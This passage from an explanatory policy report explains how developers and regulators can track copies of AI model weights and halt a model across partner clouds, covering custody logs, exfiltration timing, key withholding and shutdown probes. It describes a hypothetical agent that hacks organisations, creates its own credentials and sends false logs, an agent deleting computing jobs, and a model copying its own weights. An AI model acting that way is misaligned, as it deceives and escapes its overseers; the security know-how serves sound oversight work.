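Customers' fine-tuned versions add copies that the developer did not make. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on the customer's own data. When a customer does this on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for them. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains how the customer can encrypt that copy with their own key. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) adds that customers can copy some customised models to other regions, and that a customer who receives one from another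 account must copy it before using it. At Microsoft, a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model is available only to the customer whose data was used to fine-tune it, and that customer can delete it at any time.

Because these copies are private, the developer will probably have to ask the cloud company for them, at least as a count for each original model and region. It should also ask what form they take. Some kinds of fine-tuning produce a complete new set of weights. Others produce a small file of adjustments that does nothing without the original, so ending inference on the original stops the customer's version too. (Derived models that people make outside these services won't appear in any cloud company's count.)

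A closed customer system, such as a classified Pentagon network, needs an entry even though the developer can't see inside it. The developer knows what it delivered, to whom and when. The "who can stop it" field should name someone at the customer, and the speed field should be blank unless the customer has agreed to a test.

### One model under several names

A regulator who asks about "Claude Fable 5" has to decide whether that includes Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells as separate models. Including them could double or triple the length of the list. Somebody then has to search the records, where the model may appear under several names.

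AWS gives Fable 5 three identifiers on Bedrock. The plain one is `anthropic.claude-fable-5`, and the prefixes `us.` and `global.` on the other two set how widely AWS may route a request. Google calls the same model `claude-fable-5`. Some older models have a date in their names, and the punctuation changes with the host. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* shows that Anthropic's `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` becomes `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` at Google. In Foundry, Anthropic lets customers choose any name when they create a deployment, and its example is `my-claude-deployment`.

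Searching for the exact name of the Haiku model would miss the copies at Google. Shortening the search to `claude-haiku-4-5` would find them, but a similar search for `claude-fable-5` would also return `claude-fable-5-1`, a different model. Neither an exact search nor a shortened one would find the renamed deployment in Foundry.

For this reason the list should identify each model by the fingerprint of its weights, with every commercial name beside it. Operators often compress a model so that it runs faster or on other chips, and this changes the file and therefore its fingerprint. The developer should therefore list every approved compressed version along with the original it came from. A request to halt the original can then specify whether the compressed versions must stop too, as they nearly always should.

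### Checking the list against other records

Even a careful list can omit places where the model runs. The developer can find gaps by comparing the list with records that other people made for other purposes.

Billing records are the obvious source for the list, because finance staff want to charge for every deployment that earns money, whether or not an engineer wrote it down. They omit internal research and deployments that are running but idle. They can also lag behind actual use. Anthropic meters use of Claude in Foundry every hour, but customers get an invoice only once a month, so the meter readings are better for finding where the model is running.

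Chip allocation records show which team has which machines. They include machines used for internal research, which billing records omit, but cover only machines that the developer owns or rents. Network records can show a file as large as the weights arriving at an unlisted machine, or the model's answers leaving it, but they can't reveal a machine that is offline.

When a model runs on a partner's cloud, the useful records belong to the partner. AWS keeps most Bedrock customers' traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says this traffic is not shared with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic cannot use it to check its own list of where the models run. AWS could still supply a signed count of regions and accounts without revealing anybody's prompts, and could send it directly to the regulator.

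### Estimating how many are missing

A developer can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many deployments are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose a developer's engineering register lists 180 deployments and its billing records show 150. Staff match them up and find 135 on both.

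| | In billing records | Not in billing records |
|---|---|---|
| On the register | 135 | 45 |
| Not on the register | 15 | ? |

The developer now knows of 135 + 45 + 15 = 195 deployments. The register contains 135 of the 150 that billing found, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all deployments, then 180 is 90% of the total, and the total is 200. As a single formula:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both = 180 × 150 ÷ 135 = 200

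That leaves about five deployments that are on neither list. The standard error is a little under three, so even if the method's assumptions hold, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about ten.

The 15 deployments that appear only in billing records deserve attention first. Customers are paying for them, but they aren't on the register used by the engineers who would carry out a halt.

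Poor matching distorts the estimate. If staff miss five matches because the names differ, the overlap falls to 130 and the estimated total rises to about 208.

The method's main assumption is that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a deployment any more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails inside a company. If finance staff build the billing records from the engineering register, every deployment that engineers forgot will be missing from billing too. All 150 billing entries would then match the register, the formula would give 180 × 150 ÷ 150 = 180, and the developer would conclude that nothing was missing.

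Billing records can also omit some kinds of deployment entirely. Suppose 30 of the 180 deployments on the register are internal research, which is never invoiced. A fair comparison excludes these and matches the 150 customer deployments on the register against the 150 in billing. If 135 are on both lists, the estimated total is about 167 customer deployments, of which the developer knows 165. About two customer deployments are therefore missing from both lists, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many research deployments are missing. To estimate that, the developer needs a different second list, such as chip allocation records.

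The two-list estimate can't detect deliberately hidden copies, because whoever hides a deployment will keep it off both lists. If an employee were secretly running 20 copies, the register would still list 180 deployments and the billing records 150, with 135 on both. The estimate would still be 200, but the true figure would be at least 215, because the 20 hidden copies would add to the 195 known deployments. The estimate only accounts for deployments that people forgot to record, so a developer should not present it to a regulator as evidence about theft or concealment.

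Counting chips is better for finding hidden copies than relying on a list of deployments, because the total comes from purchase and rental contracts. If a developer has 100,000 chips and can explain what 97,000 of them are doing, it has 3,000 left to check. An insider could still disguise a hidden copy as a training run, and every chip would appear to be accounted for. An inspector can guard against this by checking, without warning, what some of the machines labelled as training are running.

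## Keeping track of the weights

The inventory of deployments shows where the model runs, but omits copies that nobody is running, such as one on a backup disk that an engineer could load the day after a halt. The custody record has to cover these copies too, starting when the training program first saves the files.

### Making the record hard to falsify

Each entry identifies the weights by their fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A partner that receives the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the developer's. If the two match, the partner has exactly the file the developer sent. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers release hashes of the model components they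 share so that recipients can verify them, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*.

If a developer encrypts each delivery of the weights with a different key, each encrypted copy has its own hash. When a copy turns up where it shouldn't be, the developer can use its hash to identify the delivery it came from. This stops working once someone decrypts the copy, because all the decrypted copies are identical.

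The log also needs protection, because an employee who made an unauthorised copy would want to remove the entry for it. In an append-only log, people and programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. One way to build one is to include the hash of each entry in the next. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, and correcting entry 41 creates a mismatch with entry 42. The developer could still rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards, so it should send the latest hash to the regulator every day. This 64-character hash reveals nothing about the entries, but the regulator can use it to detect any later change to the entries it covers.

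The chain of hashes protects only the entries already in the log. It stays intact if someone makes a copy without logging it, so the storage software should write the entries automatically instead of relying on staff to fill in a form.

Many developers also want two people to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic described its system in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the stricter of its two tiers of protection. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one stolen account would still need a second person's approval, and that person can also help confirm the record of each request.

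Two people can still collude, or the second can approve every request without reading it. A regulator can look for careless approval by asking how many requests approvers have refused. If the log shows 4,000 approvals and no refusals, the second signature is probably a formality.

### One copy's route to a partner

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants a cloud partner to host it. The table shows what should be added to the custody record at each step.

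| Step | New information in the record |
|---|---|
| The training program saves the finished weights | File names, sizes, hashes and location, and the same for versions saved earlier in training |
| Software encrypts the files | The hash of the encrypted version, the name of the key (never the key itself), the system that holds it, and the deletion of the unencrypted files |
| Engineers compress the model for the partner's chips | A new hash, with a link to the original's |
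| An engineer asks to send the compressed version | The engineer, the approver, the reason, the destination, and when permission expires |
| The files travel to the partner | Start and end times, route, and number of bytes that left |
| The partner receives them | The hash that the partner computed, the storage location, and a signed receipt |
| The partner copies them to other regions | One entry for each region, which the partner supplies |
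| A machine loads the model | The machine's identity, the time, and the release of the key |

A training program that saves its progress every six hours for 90 days makes 360 versions of the model, and the last few dozen may be nearly as capable as the finished one. A record that starts with the finished weights omits all the earlier versions.

The byte count in the fifth step is a useful check because network equipment records it independently of the engineer who sends the files. If the approved file is 1 terabyte and 2 terabytes left the building, either the transfer failed and started again or somebody sent a second copy. The log should contain enough detail to determine which happened.

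From the sixth step on, the developer depends on the partner for its entries, because under some hosting arrangements it cannot access the account that holds the weights. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners to have audit logs, integrity checks and approval controls for model deployments. These requirements give the partner a reason to keep good records, but the developer should also have a contractual right to receive those records, preferably as they are made rather than in a year-end summary.

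### Why a count of copies cannot reveal a theft

Nuclear inspectors also keep custody records, but they have a test that does not work for weights. They add the material that a plant had at the start of a period to what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there now:

missing material = starting stock + receipts − shipments − ending stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 280 and ends with 512, then 8 kilograms are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. Stealing plutonium always reduces the amount left at the plant, but small errors in weighing large stocks can hide a theft or suggest one that never happened.

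Suppose a developer starts the year with 40 copies of its weights, makes six more, erases four and ends with 42. These numbers add up, but they would also add up if someone had made an unrecorded copy and taken it home.

Other nuclear practices apply better to weights. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms so that they can tell whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. Access logs and alerts similarly detect copying of weights. A gap in these logs is more serious than a gap in a plutonium ledger, because inspectors can weigh the plutonium again, while a developer may never be able to establish whether someone made a copy during the gap.

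Two incidents at Anthropic show how such gaps arise, although neither involved stolen weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, describes a setting that turned off both the biological misuse filters on traffic from outside contractors and the logging of what those filters would have caught. Nobody noticed for eleven months. In the other incident, AI agents ran without permission checks or monitoring on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. If it had copied files instead, nothing would have gone missing to alert them.

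### How long a leak takes

Whoever takes a copy, whether an outsider, an employee or the model itself, has to move a very large file. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The transfer time is:

seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

| Outgoing speed | 1 byte per parameter (1 terabyte) | Half a byte per parameter (500 gigabytes) |
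|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |

A limit on outgoing data therefore gives a security team time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, a team that stops the transfer after one day has lost 108 gigabytes, about 11% of the larger file. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would probably finish before anyone read the alert. The right-hand column matters because a thief can compress the model first, often with only a modest loss of quality.

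*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also says that the size of these files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It adds that commercial models have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate. If a data centre sends customers a million tokens (pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 32 megabits a second, and the limit on outgoing data cannot be lower than that. A thief who could disguise the weights as a tenth of that traffic would need 29 days to send 1 terabyte.

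In 2025 Anthropic described its limits on how fast data could leave its systems as preliminary, and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. By February 2026 it listed the limits among ten notable controls and described its weights as "multi-terabyte". That size slows a theft, since 3 terabytes would take 28 days to transfer at 10 megabits a second. Neither document gives the limit itself. To judge whether it is low enough, a regulator needs that figure, the size of the smallest usable version of the model, and the time staff take to respond to an alert. The regulator also needs a list of exemptions, because Anthropic's 2025 plans included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, which implies that both existed.

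A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Evidence that nobody has done this has to come from locked rooms, searches, and controls on what staff can plug in.

### Halting a model by withholding the key

Encryption can also give the developer a way to stop copies on machines it doesn't own. The weights stay encrypted on the partner's disks, and the developer keeps the key. Starting the model then works like this:

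1. The machine sends a request to the developer's key service, with a report, signed by the machine's own security chip, of its hardware and software. (Engineers call this report an attestation too, although no person answers for it.)
2. The service checks the report against a list of approved machines and programs, logs the request, and sends the key in a form that only that machine can open.
3. The machine decrypts the weights into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
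4. After a set period, such as an hour, the program has to renew its permission. If the service refuses, the program wipes the weights from memory and stops.

To halt the model, the developer sets the service to refuse every request. After that, no machine can start the model, and the machines already running it stop within the hour. Without the fourth step, a machine that already had the key would keep running the model until somebody restarted it.

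Withholding the key also disables copies that the developer has forgotten, provided they are encrypted and nobody else has the key. A halt that depends on a complete list of copies would miss them. A tester can check that withholding the key works by picking a machine, having the developer block its key, and trying to restart the model there.

Both the developer and the partner need suitable hardware for this method. The developer needs a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the master key. Each of the partner's machines needs a security chip that proves the machine's identity. Each machine also needs a processor and AI chips that support a trusted execution environment, which can keep the decrypted weights out of reach of the machine's administrator. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature. Without it, an administrator could copy the weights from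 memory or alter the program so that it ignored the hourly renewal.

Even this hardware offers limited protection against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, which the partner's staff have and the developer's staff usually don't. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have cameras or tamper-proof entry logs for the cloud machines that hold its weights, so a senior executive at a cloud company could let a spying team in. Anthropic's policy at the time, which the post quotes, covered corporate espionage teams but excluded sophisticated insiders, and a cloud executive working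 with a spying team could count as either.

The need for reliability creates another weakness. If the key service fails, every machine that depends on it stops serving customers, so operators have good reason to keep spare keys or let machines run for days without renewal. If the partner holds a spare key, the developer can no longer halt the model on its own. A regulator should ask who else has a key and how long a machine can run without contacting the service.

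Withholding keys cannot stop a copy that has leaked in decrypted form, because it is an ordinary file that whoever has it can load without contacting anyone. Changing the key protects only the copies that are still encrypted. RAND estimated that the computing power to run a stolen model would cost the thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked irretrievably.

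### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about storing weights than the American laws and bills are. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The text, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists these measures for weights that the company has not released:

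- a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them;
- access controls on those devices, with alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device;
- encryption of at least 256-bit strength in transit and in storage, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip;
- decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory;
- trusted execution environments, "as appropriate";
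- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections.

The registry would be a good start on a custody record. Read literally, it includes a partner's machines, since it has to cover all stored copies across all devices and locations. But a list of current locations doesn't show who moved a copy or when, so a developer would have to add that history.

The registry is also internal. The EU's AI Office receives a Model Report that describes the company's security measures and explains how they meet a goal the company set for itself, so the Office could read a full account of the registry's design without seeing any of its entries. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change.

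The Code's encryption measure does not by itself let a developer halt the model by withholding the key. A Trusted Platform Module, which can hold the key, is usually inside the machine that uses it. If the partner's machine already holds the key, it can start the model without contacting the developer. A developer can therefore follow the Code's storage rules closely and still need the partner's cooperation to stop the model.

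The security commitment leaves another gap for older models because it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the leading ones, so many models that customers still use may already be exempt. A company could stop tracking copies of an exempt model and later receive an order to halt it.

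### What developers claim

Several of the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 report would make a custody record more believable. Technical restrictions prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour. If these controls work, an unrecorded copy could exist in fewer places. The list does not include a register of copies or cover who holds the decryption keys.

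Anthropic also says these controls are meant to protect against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against "sophisticated insiders" or states that use novel attacks. The February report defines such insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone who uses the two-person approval system. The August 2026 report acknowledges that no frontier developer meets the higher standard, according to ai.rud.is. It also withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions may well be sensible in a public document, but a regulator should ask for the full text before relying on any of the ten controls.

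Anthropic's safety roadmap, as of October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether a service's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The check could help confirm that a service has switched to an earlier version after a halt, but it reveals nothing about copies elsewhere.

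The usual standard for such claims is still RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack methods and five security levels. The first level should stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states its security goals in terms of these levels. The levels measure how hard the weights are to steal, so a developer could reach a high level and still have poor records of the copies it made itself.

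In a later study of how to protect research know-how, RAND treated weights as easier to protect because a company can centralise them. Each new hosting partner makes them harder to centralise.

### Proving that a copy is gone

A regulator may want copies erased as well as halted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn written statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell other companies to delete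 their copies.

Someone who lies in a sworn statement can be prosecuted, but the statement cannot reveal a copy that the signer's search missed. The FTC could tolerate this weakness because it aimed to stop companies from profiting from data they had misused, and one old copy of a photo-sorting model on a forgotten disk would do little harm. If a government considers a model dangerous, however, one surviving copy could defeat the purpose of the order.

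A certificate of destruction is more specific. The sample certificate from NIST, the American standards agency, has spaces for a disk's manufacturer and serial number, the method of destruction, how someone verified it, and who signed. A completed certificate is evidence that a particular disk no longer works, but it has to match the custody record to be evidence that the disk contained the weights and that no other disk does. If the record lists 14 disks and the partner supplies 13 certificates, the regulator can ask about the disk that has no certificate.

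Cloud storage makes this matching difficult because it splits files into pieces and spreads them across many disks that also hold other customers' data. A cloud company won't shred those disks for one developer. Ordinary deletion may remove only the reference to a file and leave the data in place for a time. The practical alternative is to destroy the encryption key, which NIST accepts as a form of erasure under certain conditions. One logged action then makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. The proof still depends on evidence that nobody kept a copy of the key or a decrypted copy of the weights.

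In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a stronger test for a single device, in which an inspector fills its entire memory with random data and then requires it to show that it has all of the data. A device with 1 terabyte of storage cannot hold 1 terabyte of random data and the weights as well. The test can miss a copy of the weights if the device has storage that the inspector doesn't know about, or if somebody moved the weights to another machine first.

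An order to halt a model may also require the developer to preserve the weights, as the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would. Deleting every copy would violate such an order, so the developer should keep one encrypted copy offline and split the key between itself and the regulator. Neither could then decrypt the copy alone. An inspector can later confirm that the copy is unchanged, without decrypting it, by hashing the encrypted file and comparing the result with the entry in the log.

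## Cutting off users, partner clouds and computing power

Withholding a decryption key stops the model only on machines that have to request one. On other machines, a developer has to stop the model with the controls that its own and its partners' engineers use to run the service. The table lists these controls from narrowest to broadest.

| Method | What it reaches | Who has to act | Record it leaves |
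|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts and keys | Chosen users | The developer's security staff | Time of each suspension, then refused requests |
| Remove the model from routing | New requests through that router | The developer's engineers | A configuration change, then request counts falling to zero |
| End sessions and agent tasks | Work already under way | Whoever runs the session or agent | A list of tasks, with the last action of each |
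| Ask a partner to revoke access | Use through the partner's service | The partner's duty staff | The notice, the reply and the partner's confirmation |
| Stop the serving machines | All inference on them, including staff use | Whoever operates the machines | Shutdown logs and chip activity |
| Cut the power | Everything on that supply | The building's operator or the electricity company | Meter readings |

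### Accounts, routes and running tasks

An account suspension takes effect when the service next checks the user's credential. Many services check once and then issue a temporary pass, so a user with a one-hour pass may keep access for up to an hour after the suspension. A developer that claims to cut users off in seconds should also state how long its passes last.

The operator can choose how much to block. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Scribner. Halting the whole account is useful when nobody knows which of a customer's agents is causing the problem.

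One account can also serve thousands of people the developer doesn't know about. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which use their own credentials to sell access to frontier models in blocked regions and do not document where requests go. Eleven used open-source software that manages keys and retries failed requests. A reseller with several keys could probably switch its customers to another key soon after the developer blocked one, so suspending accounts is a poor way to stop a whole model.

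When engineers delete the model from the router's list, new requests from everyone who uses that route either fail or go to a different model. A graph showing requests to the model falling to zero in every region is good evidence that the change took effect everywhere, but it doesn't cover research tools that connect to the machines directly.

Requests already running will continue unless somebody ends them. A chat answer usually finishes within minutes, but an agent may work for days. The developer can end an agent's program that runs on the developer's own servers. If the program runs on a customer's computer, the developer can only refuse its next request, and the customer may have set it to switch to another company's model. Neither step cancels jobs the agent has scheduled or closes accounts it has created. The record should list each agent's credentials and unfinished jobs so that staff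 can deal with them.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools have up to 30 minutes to alert staff, before the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm begins. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the full hour.

The hour also starts only when the monitoring detects something. Scribner describes Anthropic's tests of its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A developer should report its detection rate separately from its stopping time, because a fast pause doesn't help if the monitoring misses the attack.

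### What a partner has to promise

When a cloud company runs the model, the developer may have no faster way to halt it than to phone the company. The contract determines whether the company has to act on that request.

Partners already have the controls needed to halt a model, because they use them to retire old ones. In a 2024 notice, Microsoft told customers that it would start updating deployments of one OpenAI model on 5 July "to stop inference traffic" and would finish within two weeks. Two weeks is reasonable for a planned retirement, but an emergency clause would have to require the same work within hours.

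To rely on a partner in an emergency, a developer needs contract terms that:

- oblige the partner to stop inference when it receives a valid notice, and to argue about the reasons or the cost afterwards;
- cover every region, compressed version and fine-tuned version, as well as the partner's own products and staff;
- name a duty contact who is available at all hours and has the authority to act;
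- specify how the partner will check that a notice is genuine;
- forbid a restart until the developer releases the model in writing;
- require a signed confirmation that lists regions and machines, with logs that a regulator can see;
- require the partner's own customer contracts to allow immediate suspension;
- continue to apply after the hosting agreement ends, for as long as the partner has any copy.

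The deadline should have several stages. For example, a contract might allow 15 minutes to acknowledge the notice, an hour to start refusing new requests, and four hours to end inference in every region. A developer should base its own figures on what the partner has achieved in tests. The time should run from when the developer sends the notice, because if it ran from the acknowledgement, a partner with nobody on duty to acknowledge the notice would never miss the deadline.

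Compensation for a missed deadline gives the partner a reason to hurry, but it doesn't stop the model. Where the hardware allows, the developer should also be able to withhold the decryption key.

One of the partner's own products may depend on more than one operator. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, a notice from July 2026, describes adding OpenAI-operated models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft treats these separately from the OpenAI models it operates itself on Azure. Anyone trying to stop a model throughout Copilot would have to check both sets.

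OpenAI also has to negotiate with more partners than it used to. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI needs separate terms with each new host, and a complete halt takes as long as the slowest host takes to shut down its copies.

### OpenAI's block on China

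In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that it would begin blocking their access in July. The company had never supported access from China, and a spokeswoman described the change as "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

Microsoft did not follow OpenAI's ban on users in China. Its Hong Kong office said that nothing had changed for eligible Azure customers there and that OpenAI "makes its own decisions", according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that three Azure customers in China had confirmed they could use OpenAI's models.

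In October 2024, Microsoft cut off individual developers in mainland China from its Azure OpenAI service but kept its business customers. It cited local regulations and gave the individuals seven days to make other arrangements, according to MLex's *Microsoft to terminate Azure OpenAI service for individual developers in China* (2024).

The business customers still have access and now spend far more. In *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, Ford and Hawkins reported in June 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on course to spend over $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Microsoft sets its own policy on selling OpenAI's models in China. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to stop Chinese companies from copying the models by training on their outputs.

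In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that the two companies were discussing roughly another $500 million of spending by ByteDance, mainly on OpenAI's models. American lawmakers then asked Microsoft for a briefing on the talks, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

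If a regulator had asked OpenAI in August 2024 to prove that it had cut off users in China, OpenAI could have had someone in Shanghai send requests to its API and truthfully reported that every one failed. The test would still have missed customers in China who were using OpenAI's models through Azure.

This was a disagreement about who may buy a product, so it is weak evidence about how Microsoft would respond to an emergency request. It does show that a developer's decision to cut off a group of users need not bind its partner. The agreements do seem to bind Microsoft on where it hosts the models. Ford and Hawkins report that, under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft does not host them in China, for fear of theft, and customers connect to data centres in places such as Singapore. A developer that wants a reliable halt needs an equally firm term requiring its partner to stop running the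 model on request.

### Stopping the machines

Large services use software that keeps a set number of copies of a model running. If an engineer shuts down a copy without changing that number, the software treats the loss as a failure and starts a replacement, often on another machine. The engineer therefore has to set the number to zero before shutting down the copies. A tester should check the setting as well as the machines, because an idle machine may load the model again an hour later.

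Chip activity and electricity use can help confirm a shutdown. Servers draw much more power when running a large model than when idle, and the building's meters record this independently of the developer's software. But a drop in power doesn't show which model stopped, and other work on the same machines can hide a small copy that is still running.

If the software controls fail, a cooperative data-centre operator can disconnect the servers' power inside the building. The switch has to be between the servers and the backup supply, or the batteries and generators will keep the servers running. Somebody must also prevent the machines from loading the model again when the power returns.

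### Why cutting the grid is a weak backstop

Cutting the electricity is much harder for a government when the operator does not cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system this way. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law, and calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop".

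The paper places cutting grid power last among six responses. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection or withdrawal of credentials, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data-centre operator, and a compelled disconnection from the network. Officials would cut grid power only if the others had failed, which could happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, the AI system had compromised the controls, or nobody could agree in time that there was an emergency. A capable system might cause several of these failures itself by deceiving the people in charge.

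The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer cannot shut the agent down because it has no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines it runs on.

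Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could be running in more places, and those places are smaller and less visible. If the operator refused to act, officials would realistically have to compel it through the courts, which takes time.

The servers might keep running even after a lawful order. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The government sometimes relies on this backup power itself. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that households had more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

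Some new sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. When the gas turbines failed at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia, it ran on diesel generators. Ordering the local electricity company to cut power would have had little effect there.

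Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a catastrophe, governments might ignore some of the legal obstacles. Even without those obstacles, cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

The main shutdown plan in a developer's evidence should not involve the electricity company. A document that lists "disconnect power" should state who opens which switch, whether the switch also cuts off the backup supply, and whose other computers will shut down.

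### How much silence proves

To avoid relying entirely on logs from the developer and its partners, a regulator can send requests, or probes, to the places where the model used to answer. If no probe gets an answer, the result puts an upper limit on how much of the service could still be working.

Let p be the share of possible probes that would still get an answer. One random probe gets no answer with probability 1 − p, so n independent probes all get no answer with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper limit on p, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

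(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 probes, p is 0.0099, or just under 1%. If 1% or more were still answering, all 300 probes would fail less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Upper limit on the share still answering | Probes needed, all without an answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
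| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a service normally handles 100 million requests a day and the probes represent its ordinary traffic, then even after 300 failed probes it could still be answering almost one per cent of requests, or nearly a million a day.

The tester also has to choose the probes at random from the right set. Suppose a model ran in 40 regions and one still works. If the tester picks a region at random for each probe, all 300 probes will miss the working one in about one test in 2,000. If the tester instead picks regions in proportion to ordinary traffic, and the working region handles only 0.2% of it, the probes will all miss it 55% of the time. It is usually better to give every deployment on the inventory an equal chance of being probed, then send extra probes to those with the worst records. The limit does not cover deployments missing from the inventory, because no probe can reach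 them.

A failed probe should not count if it failed because the tester's internet connection was down or because the developer had suspended the tester's account. To rule out these causes, the tester can send a matching request to another model by the same route and count the failed probe only if that request succeeds. The tester's accounts should look like ordinary customers' accounts and should have had access to the model before the halt. The result covers only the hours in which the tester sent probes, so the tester should also send some the next day and the next week.

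### Which model is answering

An answer does not prove that the halted model is still running, because the service may have switched to a substitute. A host can also keep serving the halted model under another name. Asking the model what it is does not show which model is running, since the host can instruct it to give any name.

Such mismatches are common among unofficial sellers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a named model) at three shadow APIs, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. They caution that a match with a known model supports but doesn't prove the endpoint's claim, and that an endpoint that passes once may later serve a different model.

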